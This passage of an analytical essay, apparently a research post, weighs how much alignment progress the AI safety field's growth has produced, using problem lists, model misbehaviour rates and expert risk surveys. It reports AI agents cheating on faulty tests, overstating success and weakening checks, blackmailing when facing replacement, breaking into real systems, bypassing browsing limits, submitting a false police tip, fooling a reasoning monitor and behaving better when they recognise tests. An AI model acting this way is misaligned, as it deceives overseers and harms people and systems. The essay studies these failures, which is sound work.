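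The world without the extra safety work might have been safer in some respects. Dickens suspected that work on current models had crowded out more important long-term research. If he is also right that safety research accelerated AI development, AI in that world would be less capable by now. A fair comparison would include the benefit of that additional time as well as the loss of the research.

Researchers can make proper comparisons on a much smaller scale by training two copies of the same model, one with a safety technique and one without, and measuring the difference in behaviour. This shows what the technique does to that model, but not whether someone would have invented it if the field had stayed at 100 people, or how much it reduces the risk from more capable systems.

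## Progress seen in model behaviour and in research agendas

Progress during the field's growth can be measured, although nobody can observe what would have happened without that growth. Researchers had listed the main technical problems of alignment before most of the growth, so one measure is the status of those problems in 2026. Another is how often AI models misbehave in tests, but detailed records go back only to 2025.

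### Two early lists of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents. It illustrated them with an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) gives an older, more theoretical list of six main problems, each with its own supporting paper. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein put four of them under the design of highly reliable agents and treated error tolerance and value specification separately.

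In the table, "reduced" means that at least some current models fail less often than earlier ones. "Superseded" means that developers chose an approach in which the question does not arise in its original form. Researchers have not fully solved any of the eleven.

| Problem | List | The question | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 2016 | How can a system do a task without damaging things the task doesn't mention? | Reduced |
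| Reward hacking | 2016 | How can designers stop a system from scoring well by cheating? | Reduced in some models |
| Scalable oversight | 2016 | How can people supervise behaviour that is too expensive to check often? | Open |
| Safe exploration | 2016 | How can a system try new actions without disastrous mistakes? | Superseded |
| Distributional shift | 2016 | How can a system behave well in situations unlike its training? | Open |
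| Realistic world-models | MIRI | How should a system reason about a world that contains it? | Superseded |
| Decision theory | MIRI | How should a system work out which action is best? | Superseded |
| Logical uncertainty | MIRI | How likely should a system think a mathematical claim is before anyone has proved it? | Superseded |
| Vingean reflection | MIRI | How can a system trust a successor more capable than itself? | Open |
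| Error tolerance | MIRI | How can people correct or shut down a flawed system? | Reduced |
| Value specification | MIRI | How can a system learn what people value? | Reduced |

Anthropic's newer Claude models take destructive actions less often than earlier ones, so side effects count as reduced. The evidence on reward hacking is more mixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate cheat successfully. But when agents had seen no successful cheat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, while the much older GPT-4.1 cheated only 9% of the time.

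Scalable oversight is still an open problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite it as an example of research that is hard to supervise, because no benchmark can show whether a proposed solution works. A recent failure shows why this matters. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning on the record, the monitor missed the attack because it also accepted Claude's reasoning.

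The same incidents are evidence that distributional shift remains a problem. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The incidents are also relevant to safe exploration, a problem developers now mostly avoid by letting models make their mistakes in isolated environments. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

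Three of MIRI's problems concern how to design a reasoning agent from first principles. Developers have instead trained language models on huge amounts of text and turned them into capable agents without solving those problems. MIRI made theoretical progress on logical uncertainty with a 2016 method called logical induction, but its algorithm is far too slow to use. MIRI also planned a second agenda, on machine learning systems, but according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, it cancelled that agenda when two of its researchers left.

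Vingean reflection now has a practical counterpart. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This suggests that a model can help align its successor when people have already chosen the tests, but it doesn't explain how people or the weaker model could trust a successor whose reasoning they cannot follow.

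The best-known evidence on error tolerance comes from tests in which a model learns that its developers are about to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. But in a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described four new kinds of failure in AI agents. In the cases it described, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else.

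Value specification has advanced mainly because developers learned to train models on people's ratings of their behaviour. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, called this a really promising direction soon after OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint work on it. The method has since become standard, but it also encourages sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

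### How the share depends on the weights

Combining the two lists into a single percentage requires deciding how much credit to give a reduced problem and how much weight to give each problem. The table gives half credit to each of the four reduced problems and none to the others, except in the first row.

| Way of counting | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Credit only for complete solutions | 0% |
| All eleven problems weighted equally | 18% |
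| The same, leaving out the four superseded problems | 29% |
| Each of the three open problems given ten times the weight of the others | 5% |
| Each of the three open problems given a hundred times the weight | 0.6% |

Weighting all the problems equally seems to support the estimates of 5–10% per doubling, which imply 16–31% after 3.5 doublings. Weighting the open problems ten times as heavily seems to support the 1% estimate, which implies about 3.5%.

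The unequal weights are more realistic. Researchers tend to solve easier problems first, so those still open after a decade are probably harder than average. Scalable oversight may also include much of the difficulty of the other problems, since people who could reliably judge everything a system does could more easily detect its cheating and side effects. But nobody knows whether the right weight is three, ten or a hundred, so these percentages are too arbitrary to use for choosing between the estimates.

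The equal-weight share also depends on which list of problems is used. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that defines safety more broadly, including monitoring AI systems and making the wider context safer, for example by improving cybersecurity. Adding these two as open problems lowers the share from 18% to 15%, although earlier results are unchanged. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases and looks for aspects that the technical definitions miss. Fully solving a problem as defined might therefore still leave some of the harm in place.

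### Misbehaviour in successive models

Measurements avoid some of this arbitrariness, but they cover only a short period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the tests the company ran on the two models, was its first system card to include a detailed alignment assessment.

The table gives three comparisons between Claude models. The first two come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the third comes from Anthropic's September assessment.

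| Test | Comparison model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure rate on a test of reckless behaviour | 25% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Destructive actions while coding, after testers supplied the start of the model's work | 40–48% (Opus 4.6) | 18–25% (Mythos Preview) |
| A severely harmful action in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident | About 80% (Mythos 5) | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |

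These falls are much larger than any of the doubling estimates predict. If the field's staff kept growing by 40% a year, it went through only about 0.7 doublings between May 2025 and November 2026. If each doubling cut a failure rate by 10%, the rate should have fallen by about 7% of its original value in that time. A fall from 25% to 0.8% would have taken about 33 doublings.

The most likely explanation is that fixing a known failure in a particular model is far easier than removing a share of the overall risk. A developer that discovers a failure can train against it directly and has commercial reasons to do so. The doubling estimates, however, include unknown failures in systems that do not exist yet.

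Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier that did badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, so part of the improvement after it may only be a return to normal. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation.

The evidence of a trend is better for biased reasoning, Anthropic's name for reading evidence selectively to justify an action. The company checked its production models back to the Claude 4 series and found that the behaviour had generally declined, with the lowest rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced it on a held-out test. This links at least some of the improvement to deliberate safety work, although the company could not find a single cause of the original problem.

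Outside evaluators have measured how often models misbehave in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge with detailed instructions to examine 8,600 coding sessions. In sessions from a public dataset, 1.8% contained severe cases of agents overstating their success, and 1.9% severe cases of agents weakening checks on their work without permission. One agent claimed to have converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

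Anthropic's own monitoring of Mythos Preview produced much smaller numbers. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs circumvented a restriction and fewer than 0.0002% were clearly dishonest. A coding session can contain hundreds of outputs, and the definitions also differ, so the two sets of figures may not conflict. For the same reasons, comparing one evaluator's early figure with another's later one would be misleading. Zhang also warns against comparing the models in the Transluce data with each other, because people used them for different work.

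### What AI agents could fix

The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to measuring the share of a problem solved. They scored each training method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose test score rises from 40% to 55% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. This measure resembles 80,000 Hours' definition of solvability as a fraction of the remaining problem, but it covers only a single test.

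Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten model failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. An agent would propose a method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour and send the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. It also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

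The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But in two runs on sycophancy with the full system, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

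Twenty-eight experienced researchers, each with up to eight hours, also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also selected from roughly 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from luck. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score.

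The speed of these gains matters more for the doubling estimates than the contest does. If two days of automated work can noticeably reduce a failure, that failure is probably near the easy end of the range of difficulty in Cotton-Barratt's model of a field, and later ones will take much more effort. Chen and colleagues expect something similar. Their method depends on fast, cheap tests, and they note that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow. They also did not check whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

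### Failures that the tests missed

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described failures on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins during the cybersecurity exercises.

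Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in detail. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it from Anthropic almost three months later.

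Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This resembles the side effects that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, where a system pursues its task and is indifferent to everything the task leaves out. Anthropic has changed its training in response, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations. The October cases show that a problem researchers identified a decade ago can still occur when failure rates in tests are low. They do not show that Claude is getting worse, because Anthropic gave examples rather than a rate, and an agent that can use websites has more opportunities to misuse them than a chatbot does.

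Vaid found that the measured rate of cheating can depend almost entirely on the setting. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the rate to 44% (30 of 68). In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

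Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, almost always one that the reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some results were more encouraging. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates do not show how common cheating is in ordinary work. Even so, a developer that tested Luna only on its own might conclude that it had nearly eliminated reward hacking, when testing it in teams would lead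 to the opposite conclusion.

### Changing tests and models that recognise them

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. If the tests change between models, the scores may not be comparable. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed, so a later model could score worse overall without behaving any worse.

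OpenAI used a fixed test to compare five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. Each model wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 public conversations, and an AI judge graded the replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour. This makes the models easy to compare, but OpenAI pointed out that people now use AI so differently that old conversations may no longer bring out the failures that matter. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying recent conversations with each new model instead. That keeps the test realistic, but the conversations change from one model to the next.

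Models may also recognise that they are in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that such recognition rose from 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. It also described an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

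The trend has continued. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a measure based on what interpretability tools find inside a model during an audit. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 32% of audits for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

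*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it the wrong purpose made them worse. The models with the largest gaps also misidentified the purpose most often. Test scores can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and a change in scores between two models may partly reflect a change in how they interpret the test's purpose.

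### Whether this is progress on the original problem

The case for counting better behaviour as progress begins with how researchers defined the problem. Amodei and colleagues thought it more productive to study accidents in practical systems than extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and they wanted solutions testable on the systems of the day. Dewey described misalignment as a failure to make influential AI systems reliably pursue their operators' objectives. By these definitions, a model that follows instructions more reliably and cheats less often is better aligned, even if other models will succeed it.

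Some evidence also suggests that improvements carry over to more capable systems. The methods that Chen's agents found kept working on larger models, and biased reasoning declined as Claude became more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that the company's models had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. Even after the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. These findings should somewhat reassure anyone who expected systems this capable to be pursuing secret goals by now.

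That reassurance may be due to something other than safety research. The problem may have been easier than people feared, or training on human text may happen to produce fairly cooperative systems. Some of the people Dewey spoke to in 2017 expected developers to solve alignment along the way, because an AI system is only useful if it does what people want. If they were right, the improvement would have happened without most of the field's growth.

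The first argument against is the scenario that worried Wiblin most. He argued that an intelligent machine with the wrong goals would give every sign of doing what people wanted until it was certain that they could not turn it off. People therefore could not use good behaviour before that point to tell a well-aligned machine from a dangerous one.

A good test result is then weaker evidence of alignment the more often a deceptive model recognises tests. Suppose an aligned model always passes, while a deceptive one passes whenever it recognises the test and half the time when it doesn't. If the deceptive model recognises 2% of tests, it passes 51% of them, so an aligned model is about twice as likely to pass. If it recognises 40%, it passes 70%, and an aligned model is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass. If it recognises every test, both models always pass, so a pass is no evidence of alignment.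 More tests would help only if the model did not recognise the same features in each of them.

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that better measures of test awareness cannot solve this problem, because checking that they work would require data from real deployment. The most important situation is one in which a system could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely create that situation to see what the system would do. Mythos 5 presented a milder version of the same difficulty. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment that severe, and the company discovered it only after the model had attacked real systems.

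The objection is weaker for today's models than for future ones. Current models often fail tests and often reveal why in their reasoning, which a consistently deceptive system would not do. It therefore seems reasonable to count their better behaviour as real progress on reliability, but only as weak evidence about much more capable systems. The evidence would be stronger if the same fixes kept working over several generations of models. So far, Chen and colleagues have shown that an individual fix still works after, at most, a 4.7-fold increase in model size, or a little over two doublings.

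## Progress seen in expert judgements

If safety research had solved a large share of the problem, people who follow AI closely should have lowered their estimates of the risk. Surveys mostly show no such fall. But a few prominent researchers have changed their minds substantially, and the reasons they give are more useful evidence than the survey averages.

### Surveys of machine learning researchers

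The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys authors from leading machine learning conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported those for 2023. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2022, and its October 2025 *FAQ* on methods lists the results of a fourth, held in 2024, as coming soon.

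The surveys asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to give probabilities for five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Year | Whom AI Impacts surveyed | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
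| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

These medians are comparable because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same and found that adding more venues made little difference to the answers. Another team repeated the survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, which means that much of its data cannot be compared with the other surveys.

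The mean changed more than the median, falling from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. Safety research can't explain much of this. At 40% growth a year, the field's staff grew by a little over half a doubling between the two surveys. Even if each doubling removed 10% of the risk, that growth would cut the risk by about 6%, compared with the 36% fall in the mean.

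Some respondents also gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% in both years, and the mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the change in the mean has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. At 5% per doubling, all the growth in staff from 2017 to 2025 would have reduced the risk by 16%. That would have lowered the mean by only 2.5 points, a change the surveys could easily have missed.

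Small changes in wording had larger effects. Other respondents gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. This is one way AI advances could cause it, so it cannot be more likely than the broader event, but the median was 10% instead of 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were lower by nearly a factor of a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

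The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same extinction question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median for AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

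Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried people are more likely to take part. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the critics, but it weakens the surveys as evidence of progress, because people who have discussed the subject a few times at most are unlikely to know whether scalable oversight has advanced since 2017. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

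AI Impacts came closer to asking about progress when it summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. It asked respondents how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI, and the share who thought it was harder rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2023. If researchers had visibly solved a large part of the problem, one would expect that share to fall. But many other problems in AI became much easier over those seven years, so alignment could have seemed relatively harder even while researchers made progress on it.

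### Forecasters and safety researchers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

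The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of six to eight, which is much larger than the effect of 3.5 doublings at any of the proposed percentages. Later results have not shown which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another follow-up, in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI explored why they disagreed. Both projects help explain the disagreement, but neither provides a trend in the estimates.

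People who work on AI risk should know more about safety research, but surveys of them are even harder to compare. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked 44 such people how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30%. Another survey that year asked 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, for any reason. This broader risk should be at least as likely, but the median was only 10%.

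Part of the difference may come from who answered. In Bensinger's survey, MIRI's staff gave a median answer of 70% and made up 19% of those who gave an affiliation, compared with only 2% in the other survey. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal.

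*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people attending a 2026 summit on existential security, who estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%. Comparisons with the two 2021 surveys are unreliable because the questions and respondents were different. The estimated risk seems to have fallen slightly since Bensinger's survey but more than doubled since the other.

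A commenter on the summit survey pointed out that AI ethicists, who tend to worry about other harms, are unlikely to attend such an event. Optimists may also leave the field. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If others do the same, surveys of those who remain will show more pessimism even if nobody changes their mind.

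### How an estimate can rise while research succeeds

Individual estimates can change for reasons unrelated to safety research. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates records that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI working against humans at about 5%. Aird believed that Shah raised this to about 9% in the same year because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI advances suddenly.

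A simple example shows how such changes can hide progress. Suppose a survey finds a median risk of 5%, and a later one finds 8%. In between, the safety field doubles 3.5 times and each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, so safety work removes about 16% in total. Without that work, the second estimate would have been

8% / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 9.5%

The work therefore lowered the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points, although it still rose by 3 points overall.

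Everything else together must have multiplied the estimate by about 1.9. For example, faster AI development might have raised it by 40%, and a more worried group of respondents might have raised it by another 36%:

5% × 0.84 × 1.40 × 1.36 ≈ 8%

In this case the original respondents would have answered about 5.9% the second time. Most of the apparent increase would come from asking different people, and safety work would have offset more than half the effect of faster AI development.

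The same two surveys are also consistent with safety research having achieved nothing while other causes multiplied the estimate by 1.6. An unchanged estimate is just as ambiguous, because a median that stayed at 5% could mean that safety work removed 16% of the risk while other causes raised it by 19%.

A change of definition can easily have an effect of this size. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction. Asking the same people the same question each time would remove two sources of confusion, but their answers would still reflect both AI progress and safety progress. AI Impacts partly deals with this in its main question by telling respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. But respondents who expect this to happen sooner may still give a higher risk because they think safety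 researchers will have less time to prepare.

It would be more useful to ask the same people to estimate both today's risk and what it would be if the safety field had stayed at its 2017 size. Their answers would still be guesses, but about the effect that the doubling estimates describe. Aird's database suggests how rough they might be. In 2019, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, put the expected loss from a failure to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, and added, "I made up 10%, it’s kind of a random number."

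### Verdicts on alignment itself

Researchers who explain their views provide evidence missing from a single probability. Jan Leike, whom 80,000 Hours consulted for its 2017 profile, now leads alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he writes that he is more optimistic about alignment than ever.

Leike had been worried in early 2025. AI companies were training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and some researchers feared that this would produce deceptive agents with their own goals. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and Leike wrote an internal memo about his concerns. Anthropic's models then improved in three successive releases between May and November, according to automated alignment audits. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike's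 main lesson was that simple interventions, such as adding suitable training examples, work very well.

This is evidence that deliberate safety work helped, since the models improved while the training that Leike feared was still increasing. The evidence covers only six months, though, and the essay came before the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported in September 2026. Leike also writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

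David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his estimate much more. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This is a relative fall of 80–90%. If 3.5 doublings of the safety field had caused the whole fall, each doubling would have removed 37–48% of the remaining risk, several times more than even the 10% estimate.

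A better explanation is that Dalrymple learned the problem was easier than he had thought. He found current models more aligned than he expected. One possible reason, given by Garriga-Alonso, is that models learn to understand human values well from the human writing in their training data. Developers use that writing mainly because it makes models more capable, so most of its benefit to alignment should not count as a return on direct safety effort. Garriga-Alonso also thinks AI is advancing smoothly enough for researchers to fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes.

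Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but his late-2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers have seen little evidence about the hardest parts. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical question of P versus NP. If researchers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, alignment is at the steam-engine end and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo.

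In early 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three possible problems would be catastrophic. The essay reviews them.

| Possible problem | Chance of being catastrophic, early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
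| Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | The most worrying, and not yet seen in earnest |

If the three problems are independent and his other estimates stayed the same, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic fell from 32–43% to 29–39%, a relative fall of 7–9%. This is about the fall we would expect from the growth in the field's staff over those two years at 5–10% per doubling, but the match is a coincidence. Hubinger lowered the first estimate because researchers had found that the problem probably wasn't there, so they did not need to solve it. Larger models trained on text had not become misaligned, as he and his co-authors had predicted in 2023.

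In September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic in protest, Hubinger gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of AI causing human extinction, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* gives the period as the next ten years. Hubinger considered current models low-risk but worried that AI would improve itself until it became superintelligent. He said that Anthropic had no solution for aligning such a system and no clear sign of being on the way to one. This estimate is not comparable with his earlier ones because it covers only extinction within ten years.

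Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, takes a position between Leike's and Hubinger's. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to keep up with the rising stakes. This would explain how research can succeed without lowering the risk. Barak expects further progress to come from many rounds of experiments rather than from one clever idea. If he is right, returns should look more like those of a field with many problems than those of a single puzzle.

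Barak and Hubinger disagree about whether the hard part has begun. Hubinger thinks people can still understand what models are doing by reviewing it directly. Barak thinks models have arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, and that alignment has kept improving because developers can use models to monitor each other. If he is right, this is evidence of progress on scalable oversight. He warns that this monitoring depends on models not colluding or secretly pursuing their own aims, and that if they started to, even measuring their alignment would become difficult.

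### Leaving the hard part to AI

Leike's optimism depends partly on a plan to have AI solve the hardest problem, aligning superintelligence. People would only have to build an AI that does alignment research as well as they do and is trustworthy enough to do it honestly. Because this AI would be no more capable than its supervisors, they could still check its work.

But some of that work would be hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated researchers would eventually have to estimate the probability that the next generation of AI is not secretly scheming, an estimate that involves many judgements people cannot easily verify. A commenter on Leike's essay added that human scientists catch each other's errors partly because they make different ones, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Leike acknowledges that his team made little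 progress in 2025 on tasks where success is hard to define, but thinks researchers can measure enough of alignment research for AI to speed it up greatly. Hubinger also supports the plan, but wants people to keep working on the hard problems in case the automated researchers arrive too late or need to be aligned by methods that do not exist yet.

None of these researchers puts a number on how much of alignment has been solved, but some of their statements imply something about the returns to more effort. Russell told an interviewer in December 2025 that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to meet the standards society accepts for nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation. If each doubling of the safety field cut the remaining risk by 10%, making AI a million times safer would take about 131 doublings, so the field's growth alone could never achieve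 it.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. But he believes the risk depends strongly on how much effort the world makes, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a return of 1% per doubling, unless most of the reduction would come from governments slowing AI development and very little from additional research.

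## Which of the original assumptions fail

The doubling estimates depend on four assumptions besides logarithmic returns: that the problem stays the same size while people work on it, that people have time to do the work, that partial progress is worth something, and that extra effort does not make things worse. The assumptions about size and time have held up worst since 2017.

### A problem of fixed size

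Proving a theorem is a problem of fixed size, because the theorem doesn't get harder while mathematicians work on it. Alignment may be different. AI developers keep building more capable systems, and each one may fail in ways that earlier systems could not. The chance of success might then depend on how much effort goes into safety relative to capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. In that case, growth in capabilities research cancels growth in safety research:

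net doublings = log₂(growth in safety effort) − log₂(growth in capabilities effort)

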